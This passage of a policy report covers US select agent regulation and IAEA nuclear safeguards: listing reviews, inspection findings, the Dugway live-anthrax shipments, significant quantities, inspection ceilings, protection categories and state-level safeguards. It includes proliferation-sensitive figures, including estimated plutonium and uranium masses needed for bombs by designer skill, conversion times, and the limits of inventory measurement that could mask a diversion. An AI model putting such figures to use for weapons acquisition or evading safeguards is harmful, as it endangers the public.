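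The programme can also exclude a strain that has lost most of its ability to cause disease. In 2024 it received one new exclusion request, for a weakened African swine fever virus, and refused it. Exclusion ends if a change restores that ability. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024) records that CDC confirmed that certain mutations made an excluded vaccine strain of Junín virus more virulent, so versions with those mutations are select agents again. Anyone who modifies an excluded strain therefore needs to know which genetic changes would end its exclusion.

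### A biennial review that took almost five years

The 2002 Act requires the health department to review and republish its list at least every two years. Officials must consider an agent's effect on health, how contagious it is, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else they think appropriate. In practice they also look at how stable the agent is in air and how easy it is to produce or genetically alter.

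The latest completed review began with a call for comments in March 2020. Of 335 responses, 325 supported removing one or more species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and occasionally people. A federal committee discussed the comments at seven meetings that year. The health department published its proposal in January 2024 and the final rule in December (*Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, Federal Register, 2024). In its companion rule (Federal Register, 2024), the agriculture department defended the timing by arguing that the review started within two years of the end of the previous one. On that reading, the law limits the time between reviews but not how long a review can take.

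According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, five agents came off the list on 16 January 2025: three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and a fungus-like organism that attacks maize. Officials had also proposed removing the bacteria that make botulinum toxin from Tier 1, but kept them there after the comment period.

The delay hindered *Brucella* research. Brucellosis rarely kills or spreads between people, and antibiotics work against it. Even so, laboratories registered the three species with CDC more often than any other agents in 2024. Livestock groups complained that the controls held back better diagnostic tests, while existing tests gave false positives that threatened farm businesses. APHIS, the agriculture department's animal and plant health service, acknowledged that the select agent rules limit the amount and types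 of research laboratories can do.

### What inspectors find

The Federal Select Agent Program's newest annual report covers 2024. At the end of that year, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people had access to select agents. Inspectors made 196 visits during the year. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred one institution to investigators for failings in its inventory and records.

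Inspectors recorded about 3,450 breaches of the regulations, which they call "departures", between 2019 and 2023, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*. Biosafety accounted for 1,511 of them and security for 453. Three-quarters of the departures were low severity, meaning they were unlikely to pose an immediate threat.

The programme highlights a fall in the share of serious departures, from 6.7% in 2019 to 3.6% in 2023. That fall calls for some caution, because inspectors found 12 serious departures in 2022, when they announced nearly all their visits, and 28 in 2023, when they arrived unannounced at 41%. More visits also targeted high-risk areas in 2023, so the lack of notice may not explain the whole increase. The totals combine Tier 1 laboratories with the rest, so they cannot show whether the extra duties improve compliance.

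Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. One institution recovered the missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping. Laboratories also submitted 273 reports of releases, which include any exposure of a worker, and none led to illness. Registered institutions submitted 83 of these reports. The other 190 came from unregistered places such as hospital laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample on an open bench before they know what it contains. Of the 945 people who received monitoring or treatment, 876 worked with unregistered laboratories.

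Registration also misses forgotten stocks. In 2014 staff found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland. A federal notice of September 2026 says that select agents have been discovered at least 100 times since 2003 at unregistered facilities, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*.

### Live anthrax from a registered laboratory

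In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah registered to possess the bacterium. Dugway irradiated spores to kill them, then sent them out for uses such as testing detectors. A Defense Department review that July found that Dugway had shipped live spores over about a decade to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries. Later tracing raised the count to about 190 laboratories, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

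The review found live spores in 17 of 33 batches that Dugway had irradiated. Staff had tested too little of each batch to detect a few survivors, and there was no national standard for proving that spores were dead. The select agent rules do not cover dead organisms, so once a batch had passed Dugway's own test, Dugway could ship samples from it without transfer approval and the recipients needed no registration.

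Anthrax had been in Tier 1 since the tier began, but the extra requirements guard against intruders and untrustworthy staff, and would not have exposed a faulty method of killing spores. Regulators could, however, suspend a laboratory's registration, and CDC suspended Dugway's at the end of August. From 2017, the rules required laboratories to validate their inactivation methods and certify the results. The health department proposed further clarification in 2024, then deferred it to a separate rule.

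### Did the rules drive laboratories away?

A 2010 PNAS paper by Dias and colleagues compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law, using a common hospital bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, as a control. Output grew, more scientists entered the field, and collaboration did not become concentrated in a few dominant institutions. But authors left the field faster than in the control group, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding.

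The rise in cost is hard to attribute to the rules alone. Federal spending on biodefence surged after the anthrax letters, and some of it went to buildings and vaccine development, which yield few papers per dollar. The study also predates Tier 1, so it cannot measure the cost of the duties Tier 1 added.

There is some evidence that laboratories gave up agents. In October 2001, before the new law existed, Iowa State University destroyed a collection of anthrax strains rather than guard it. The number of registered institutions fell from 291 at the end of 2015 (Healio, *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015*, 2016) to 230 at the end of 2024, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents, which could mean that they had finished a project or that they wanted to avoid the paperwork. An unregistered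 laboratory that identifies a select agent in a sample must register, transfer the agent or destroy it, and destroying it is often easiest.

The share of institutions registered for Tier 1 agents has stayed at around half since 2015, which suggests that the Tier 1 duties were not a particular deterrent. However, some laboratories may have dropped their Tier 1 agents earlier, when the duties took effect in 2013.

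## How do nuclear rules turn quantities of material into tiers?

Nuclear authorities grade the same few materials on three scales. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, measures stocks in "significant quantities" and plans inspections around them. Categories I to III determine how heavily a site must guard its material against theft. US licence classes determine what an operator must prove before it can start work.

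The same material can rank low on one of these scales and high on another, though people often confuse them. Suppose a laboratory has 3 kg of separated plutonium. That is less than half a significant quantity, and IAEA inspectors would normally make at most one routine visit a year. But the guarding rules place it in Category I, which requires the strictest protection.

### Plutonium and enriched uranium

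About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or more, though experts dispute whether that is the right threshold. Reactors also produce plutonium in their fuel, where it stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until a reprocessing plant separates it.

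Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are "direct use" materials, because a bomb-maker could use them without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium are "indirect use" materials, and so is thorium.

### Significant quantities and detection times

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the making of one nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives these values:

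| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The figure for highly enriched uranium counts only the uranium-235, so at 90% enrichment one significant quantity is about 28 kg of metal. These values set the size of the loss that inspectors try to detect and don't limit what a country may own. At a given plant, the IAEA aims to be able to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more during the accounting period.

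Inspectors also need to find out in time, so the IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes that the country has already built the workshops, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear components. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, compared these estimates with the IAEA's detection goals in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), which quotes the goals below from the 2001 glossary.

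| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Compounds of the same materials, including fresh plutonium fuel | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

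These were default goals, and the IAEA could accept longer periods where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. It now plans inspections for each country as a whole.

Cochran found the estimate for metal realistic because he calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But at that pace, a country that started with metal could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the IAEA's one-month deadline for detection. Even immediate detection would leave little time for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff must report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council.

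### Where the numbers came from

The IAEA's board approved the model text for safeguards agreements in 1971. The text committed inspectors to the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but defined neither term. An advisory group of technical experts worked on the definitions for several years and proposed numbers in 1977. According to Cochran, the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. The 2022 glossary still lists the significant quantities as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

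### Is 8 kg too much?

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and it was one of the first nuclear devices ever built. The US Energy Department has since declassified a statement that 4 kg is hypothetically enough for one device. NRDC estimated how much material designers of different skill would need:

| Explosive yield | Plutonium: low, medium, high skill (kg) | Highly enriched uranium: low, medium, high skill (kg) |
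|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3, 1.5, 1 | 8, 4, 2.5 |
| 20 kilotons (about the size of the Nagasaki bomb) | 6, 3.5, 3 | 16, 9, 5 |

Based on these estimates, NRDC called for the IAEA to cut its values for direct-use material by a factor of about eight, which would lower the value for plutonium to 1 kg.

The IAEA answers that a significant quantity includes the metal a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacture, as well as the amount inside the finished bomb. IAEA officials have also argued that the values concern a country that is making its first device and would lack the techniques of an established nuclear power.

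This defence is fair for a beginner, because NRDC's own estimate of 6 kg for a 20-kiloton bomb leaves 2 kg for losses. It is much weaker for a competent designer who needs only 3 kg. That designer would have to lose 5 kg in manufacture to use up a significant quantity, and much of the scrap from casting and machining can be melted down and reused. By contrast, NRDC's proposed significant quantity of 1 kg matches what the most skilled designer would need for the smallest bomb in its table.

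A lower value would also be hard to verify. At a reprocessing plant, measured and recorded stocks typically differ by 0.5% to 1% of the material that passes through, according to Cochran. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of used fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, so the difference is 4 to 8 kg. At a plant ten times larger, it is 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities. If the value fell to 1 kg without more precise measurements, the same difference would equal 40 to 80 significant quantities. This is a practical reason to keep the present figure, but it does not show that 8 kg is the right estimate of what a bomb needs.

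Cochran also points out that the significant quantity set for low-enriched uranium understates what a country could make from it. About 375 kg of uranium at just under 20% enrichment counts as one significant quantity, but further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which counts as three.

### How long can inspectors stay?

Countries that accept IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also limit them. Paragraphs 78 to 80 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the 1971 model text, set the limits in inspector-days. An inspector-day allows one inspector up to eight hours at a plant, and 300 inspector-days make an inspector-year.

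Nuclear rules set tier boundaries in **effective kilograms**, a unit that weights material by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium at 4% is therefore 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms, while a tonne at 90% is 810.

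The IAEA may spend the following on routine inspections each year, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater:

| Type of site | Annual ceiling |
|---|---|
| Any site with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactors and sealed stores above that | 50 inspector-days |
| Other plants with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, but never below 450 (1.5 inspector-years) |
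| All other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

For a plutonium fuel plant with 400 effective kilograms, the formula gives 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days, or two inspector-years. For plants with less than 225 effective kilograms, the floor of 450 inspector-days applies because the formula would give a lower number.

| Effective kilograms | 30 × √E | Ceiling (inspector-days) | Days per effective kilogram |
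|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 450 | 4.5 |
| 225 | 450 | 450 | 2 |
| 400 | 600 | 600 | 1.5 |
| 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 |

Above the floor, a plant with four times as much material gets only twice as many inspector-days. The model text gives no derivation for the square root, but it requires the IAEA to keep inspections to the minimum needed for them to be effective. Some of the work, such as auditing the accounts and calibrating instruments, takes nearly as long at a small plant as at a large one. Cameras and seals can also cover more material without more inspectors. Politics also played a part, because countries with large civil nuclear industries, including West Germany and Japan, wanted to avoid disruption at their plants and protect their commercial secrets.

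However, the square root fits poorly with a fixed significant quantity. If someone has taken 8 kg of plutonium from a store of identical containers, the chance of finding the loss depends on the fraction of containers inspectors open, so they must open twice as many in a store twice as large to have the same chance. At large plants, instruments have to cover the shortfall in inspection. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

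The steepest step is at 5 effective kilograms. A plutonium plant just below that threshold can receive at most one routine inspection a year, while one just above it can receive up to 450 inspector-days. The limit also depends on the type of material. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of uranium fuel a year at 4% enrichment has a throughput of 1,600 effective kilograms and can receive up to 740 inspector-days. A plutonium plant with the same throughput in effective kilograms can receive up to 1,200. Inspectors must normally give the country a week's notice before visiting the uranium factory but only 24 hours for the plutonium plant, and they may make some visits unannounced.

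Actual inspections can fall well short of the ceilings. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 sites in 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement. That is about two per site. Cochran wrote in 2005 that tight budgets and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the detection goals implied.

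### What Categories I to III add

IAEA inspectors look for diversion by a government, and they do not guard anything. Protection against theft is each country's own responsibility. The IAEA publishes recommendations for it in a document known as INFCIRC/225, first issued under that number in 1975. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, uses essentially the same three categories:

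| Fresh (unirradiated) material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 at 20% enrichment or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 at 10% to 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 above natural level, below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

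Category I starts at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth of one for highly enriched uranium. A lower threshold makes sense for theft because a group could combine material from several sites, and because guards have to stop a thief during the theft, whereas inspectors can discover a loss afterwards.

The next table combines INFCIRC/225's advice on barriers at permanent sites with the convention's minimum standards for guards and transport on international shipments:

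| Subject | Category III | Added for Category II | Added for Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | An area with controlled access | A protected area with a physical barrier, intrusion sensors and few entrances | An inner area inside the protected one, with a strongroom for storage |
| Guards and access | Control over who enters | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices | Guards in close contact with a response force; access only for people who have passed a trustworthiness check |
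| Transport | Sender, carrier and receiver agree arrangements in advance, including when and where responsibility changes hands | Nothing further | Escorts who watch the shipment constantly and can call a response force |

INFCIRC/225 also recommends that nobody work alone in a Category I inner area, so an insider would need an accomplice. As with Tier 1 select agents, the top category adds checks on staff as well as stronger barriers.

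Used reactor fuel can be placed in a lower category because its radiation makes it dangerous to steal. A country may lower certain materials by one category while they emit more than 1 gray of radiation per hour at a distance of one metre without shielding. A thief who stood that close for several hours would probably receive a fatal dose. Radioactivity fades, so old fuel can return to its original category.

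INFCIRC/225 is advisory unless a national law or a supply contract makes it binding. The original convention mainly covered international transport, and an amendment that took effect in 2016 extended it to material in use, storage and transport within a country. In 2022 the convention had 164 members, but only 131 countries had ratified the amendment, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a project of Hiroshima Prefecture.

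### What a US applicant must prove

US law classes reactors by purpose. Section 103 of the Atomic Energy Act covers commercial reactors, and section 104 covers those for medical treatment and for research and development. Congress told regulators to regulate research reactors as lightly as safety and national security allow. Under a 2019 law, a research reactor can stay in class 104 if its operator recovers no more than 75% of the reactor's annual costs through commercial sales, and no more than 50% through sales of energy. Two reactors with the same fuel and power could therefore belong to different classes because one recovers more of its costs through sales.

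Applicants for both commercial power reactors and research reactors must analyse possible accidents and show that the public would be safe. For a commercial power reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a far larger case, with detailed evidence on the design, the site, emergency plans and the money to run the plant. Small research reactors hold much less radioactive material, so their operators can often satisfy the NRC with simpler analyses.

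A commercial applicant can choose among three sets of NRC licensing rules. Under Part 50, it obtains a permit to build and later a licence to operate. Part 52 allows a combined licence for both. The newer Part 53, which grew out of the same 2019 law, suits designs that differ from today's water-cooled reactors. Under Part 53, the applicant analyses the risks of its own design and uses the results to decide which equipment needs the strictest standards. The applicant therefore submits different evidence, but the reactor stays in the same tier, class 103.

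For fuel facilities, the NRC again sets tiers by quantity, using three categories with nearly the same thresholds as INFCIRC/225. If a site has a mixture of materials, the NRC adds the weight of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium to 2.5 times the combined weight of plutonium and uranium-233. A total of 5 kg or more puts the site in Category I. For example, 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium would each be Category II separately, but together they count as 5.5 kg and need Category I protection.

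The two Category I fuel plants in the United States, in Virginia and Tennessee, produce fuel for the Navy's reactors. Fuel plants that supply ordinary power stations are in Category III. Category II had little commercial use until developers of new reactors began seeking fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%.

A Category I applicant must show that it could defeat an armed attempt to steal material and that it could quickly detect the loss of 5 kg, as calculated by the formula. It must also measure its entire stock at least every six months, compared with nine months for Category II and twelve for Category III. Whatever its category, any fuel plant that processes more than a critical mass (enough to sustain a chain reaction) must show that accidents with severe consequences are highly unlikely.

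### The small quantities protocol

The IAEA's lowest tier is for countries with little or no nuclear material. Since 1974, a small quantities protocol has let them suspend most of the requirements of their safeguards agreement. To qualify, a country must stay below several limits, including 1 kg of plutonium and 10 tonnes of natural uranium (one significant quantity).

Under the 1974 text, a country reported its nuclear imports and exports once a year. It did not have to give the IAEA an initial list of its nuclear material or admit inspectors. As a result, the IAEA could not check whether a country was entitled to the exemption. A government could also start building a reactor without losing its protocol, as long as no nuclear material had reached the site. It only had to submit the design before the material arrived.

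In September 2005 the IAEA's board judged the small quantities protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. Countries with the revised protocol must provide an initial list of their nuclear material, give early information about any planned facility, and let inspectors in. A country loses eligibility for the protocol as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility.

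The board could not impose the revised protocol on countries that already had the original, because each had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 86 countries had the revised protocol in June 2025 and 13 still had the original, together more than half of the countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Sada El-Balad reported that the number with the original fell from 15 to 11 during 2025, because Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia accepted the revised protocol.

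The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether countries with the original protocol keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Most of them have little nuclear activity, but Saudi Arabia kept the original protocol while building a research reactor in Riyadh and planning nuclear power stations. It gave up the protocol in 2024, according to the IAEA, and now has to accept regular inspections.

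## Why did the IAEA move from uniform criteria to state-specific safeguards?

The IAEA changed its approach because Iraq secretly worked on nuclear weapons in the 1980s while inspectors checked the material it had declared. Inspectors visited each type of plant on a uniform schedule, which gave them little chance of finding a plant that a government had hidden. The agency now assesses each country as a whole, estimates how quickly that country could obtain material for a bomb, and concentrates on the fastest routes. This gives its staff more discretion, and Russia and other countries feared that politics would influence the assessments.

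### The Safeguards Criteria

From the late 1980s, inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, which listed the required activities for each type of facility and material. Two identical reactors got the same schedule whichever countries they were in. The Criteria combined detection deadlines, such as one month for fresh plutonium, with target probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90% for detecting a loss. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the higher targets applied to material that a bomb-maker could use directly.

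The target detection probability greatly affects how much inspectors have to check. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers, and someone would have to empty four to obtain one significant quantity. Inspectors who choose containers at random must open 44 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the emptied ones, 16 for a 50% chance and six for a 20% chance.

The deadlines were based on the assumption that any country might already be equipped to make a bomb. This spared the IAEA's staff from judging individual countries, but it wasted effort. Inspectors were supposed to check used reactor fuel just as often in a country with no known means of extracting plutonium as in one with a reprocessing plant. The Criteria also listed tasks without giving their purpose, so staff concentrated on completing the list.

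### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which required it to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel.

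The IAEA had the legal right to make sure that a country had declared everything, and its board reaffirmed this in 1992. But in practice, routine inspections took place only at declared sites. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but a government could refuse, as North Korea did in 1993. From 1995 the IAEA made fuller use of its existing powers, for instance by collecting dust samples that could reveal undeclared work, but it needed new powers to go further.

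### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

The board approved those powers in 1997, in a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must report on activities that may involve no nuclear material, including research on the fuel cycle, the manufacture of specialised equipment, and plans for the next ten years. It must also report its uranium mines and describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can check these reports through "complementary access", usually at 24 hours' notice.

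Countries can choose whether to adopt the protocol. In June 2025 it was in force in 144 countries, while another 47 had a safeguards agreement without it, according to the IAEA.

The protocol also allows the IAEA to reach a stronger conclusion. Where a country has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Where the protocol is also in force, it can draw the **broader conclusion** that *all* nuclear material did, but only if staff find no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA reconsiders both conclusions every year and accepts that the broader one falls short of absolute assurance.

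The EU told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 countries in 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements. The IAEA also reported a total of 75 for 2024, when Morocco qualified for the first time. A country can lose the status without doing anything wrong. Ukraine, which used to qualify, again failed to do so in 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of its material.

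Countries with the broader conclusion can move to **integrated safeguards**, under which the IAEA relaxes some routine inspections. For example, if the IAEA is confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, it can check that fuel less often. Australia became the first country under integrated safeguards in 2001.

### From facilities to paths

Integrated safeguards still relied on the Criteria, with adjustments. In 2004 the IAEA began using the term "state-level concept" for a more general method, and it described that method to its board in a 2013 report (GOV/2013/38) and the 2014 supplement (GOV/2014/41). For a country with a comprehensive agreement, staff proceed in four steps:

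1. **Find the paths.** Staff work out every technically plausible way the country could acquire material for a bomb. They do not judge whether its government wants one.
2. **Set technical objectives.** For each step on a path, staff define what inspectors would need to detect.
3. **Set priorities.** Short paths and those that involve sensitive material get more attention.
4. **Choose measures.** Staff select inspections, cameras, satellite images or other methods that the country's agreements allow, and put them into a yearly plan.

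In the 2014 supplement's example of a path, a country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a hidden workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to make plutonium, and extract the plutonium in a second hidden plant. The IAEA would then have four objectives, one for each step. The diversion and the irradiation would take place at declared sites, where inspectors can look for them directly.

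Staff consider six factors when they plan safeguards for a country:

| Factor | Example | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements in force and the IAEA's latest conclusion | The country has the Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion | Objectives and available measures |
| Fuel cycle and technical capabilities | The country can enrich uranium | Paths and priorities |
| National accounting system | The government inspects its own plants with its own equipment | Scope for joint inspections |
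| Measures the IAEA can use there | Cameras can send images to headquarters | Choice and frequency of measures |
| Cooperation | Reports arrive on time and inspectors get visas | Focus and frequency of checks |
| The IAEA's experience | Power cuts disable equipment, or discrepancies remain unresolved | Choice of measures and evaluation of results |

In 2024 the IAEA finished revising the procedure for countries with the broader conclusion. Staff now sort paths by how long a country would need to complete them: two years or less, two to five years, or longer. They keep the estimates consistent by using standard processing times for a model hidden plant, which experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define. Each path has a detection goal, and staff set targets for its steps that together meet that goal.

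Inspectors can cover a path well without near-certain detection at every step. In a simplified example, if they have a 50% chance of detecting one step and an independent 60% chance of detecting another, their chance of missing both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which gives them an 80% chance of detecting the path.

### Two countries with the same reactor

Two imaginary countries, A and B, own identical research reactors. Country B also has hot cells, shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material by remote control. The times below are invented.

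| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cycle | Reactor only, with imported fuel | Reactor, uranium conversion plant and hot cells |
| Agreements | Comprehensive agreement, Additional Protocol, broader conclusion | Comprehensive agreement only |
| Fastest path | Build a hidden reprocessing plant, then divert used fuel to it | Divert used fuel and extract plutonium in the hot cells |
| Time needed | Four years | One year |
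| Checks at the reactor | Fewer than under the Criteria, perhaps some at short notice | Much as under the Criteria |
| Checks elsewhere | Complementary access to other buildings and sites | Inspections of the conversion plant and hot cells; satellite images and published research |

Both reactors would get the same inspections under the Criteria, but the state-level concept would allow fewer at Country A's reactor because the country's path to a weapon is longer and the IAEA has looked for undeclared plants there. Inspectors would watch Country B's declared sites closely but would have weaker powers to look for undeclared ones.

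The two causes can be separated. If Country B adopted the Additional Protocol and earned the broader conclusion, the IAEA could reduce routine inspections there too. It would probably still inspect Country B more than Country A, because the hot cells would still shorten Country B's path.

### Could tailoring become discrimination?

Russia was the most prominent critic of state-specific safeguards when IAEA members debated them between 2012 and 2014. Russia and other critics argued that if staff could vary inspections by country, political views could affect their choices. They also worried that a government could supply misleading intelligence to bring a rival under suspicion. Some members thought the IAEA's staff had developed the approach without enough direction from the countries that govern the agency.

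The IAEA's Secretariat replied that the six factors were objective and that staff would apply them to every country in the same way. It said most of its information would still come from governments and inspections, and staff would check anything that came from elsewhere. The Secretariat also denied that the concept gave it new powers, since each country's legal agreements would still limit what it could do.

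The Secretariat issued the 2014 supplement after six technical meetings with member countries. It declared its list of six factors exhaustive and ruled out political considerations. Staff could change how often and how thoroughly they used existing measures, but could not use the concept to obtain Additional Protocol access from a country that had not adopted the protocol. They would also consult a government before changing inspections in its country. The IAEA's General Conference, which includes all member countries, later welcomed these clarifications.

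This largely settled what the IAEA could legally do, but it gave countries few ways to check how staff used their discretion. *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper by Bytchkov and Cooley from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, notes that the plans are internal documents that even the country concerned cannot read in full. It adds that results depend on each team's judgement of what a country could build and how soon. Some factors leave less room for judgement, since inspectors can verify that a country has a reprocessing plant and count its late reports, but outsiders cannot see how much weight a team gives to poor cooperation.

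Bytchkov and Cooley called for performance targets and for comparisons between plans. The 2024 revision did not make the plans public, but it introduced targets and standardised much of the analysis, which should make it harder for two teams to treat similar countries differently.

Uniform criteria also treated countries unequally. Countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada, received heavy inspection even when nothing suggested a hidden programme. The Secretariat promises equal treatment only among countries with the same type of safeguards agreement. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states offer lists of facilities from which the IAEA selects some to inspect, while countries with comprehensive agreements must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

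### Has it saved effort?

By the end of 2019 the IAEA had produced tailored plans for 132 of the 183 countries where it applied safeguards, according to Bytchkov and Cooley. Of those 132, 67 had the broader conclusion. Of the 44 countries with only a comprehensive agreement, 27 had a tailored plan, and all 27 held little or no nuclear material. The IAEA had therefore not yet produced a plan for any of the ten countries with larger programmes and no Additional Protocol, where hidden activities would be hardest to rule out.

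By June 2025 the agency had applied its revised method to 45 countries, all of which had received its broader conclusion. Almost all could expect the same number of field visits as before or fewer, and a few could expect slightly more.

The IAEA published a comparison of costs in 2014:

| Countries | Number | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
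| Both agreements, no broader conclusion yet | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

Per unit of material, safeguarding the last group cost at least 15 times as much as safeguarding the first. Integrated safeguards explain only part of that gap. Large nuclear industries hold a lot of used fuel, which seals and cameras can monitor cheaply, while even a small programme needs some inspections. The last group also included Iran, whose enrichment plants needed unusually frequent visits.

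A linear regression on the IAEA's yearly figures, published in 2024, also suggests that integrated safeguards save inspectors' time. The analysis covered two other innovations, remote transmission of data from monitoring equipment and voluntary contributions from member countries, but integrated safeguards had the most significant effect on inspector-days. A second analysis used the number of inspections to check the result.

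Yearly totals provide few data points, and many things changed at once as the system grew, so the regression cannot firmly establish cause. Inspector-days also leave out work at headquarters, where staff now spend more time analysing information. The analysis measures effort and assumes that safeguards stayed equally effective.

The overall workload is still large. In 2024, inspectors visited more than 1,300 facilities and completed over 3,000 inspections, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*.

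### Iran since June 2025

Iraq hid its programme from inspectors who visited only declared sites. In Iran, the IAEA knew a great deal about the declared programme but then became unable to monitor most of it. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. But their knowledge already had important gaps, because in February 2021 Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended their access to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

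Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and it no longer knows where that uranium is. At 60% enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

Damage from the attacks explains only part of the IAEA's loss of access in Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. Iran agreed procedures for inspecting all its declared sites in September 2025, then cancelled the agreement in November. The IAEA had resumed some work in Iran but stopped again after the United States and Israel launched new attacks in February 2026. By November 2026 its inspectors had returned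 only to the Bushehr power station. Iran argues that normal safeguards are impossible while it faces attack.

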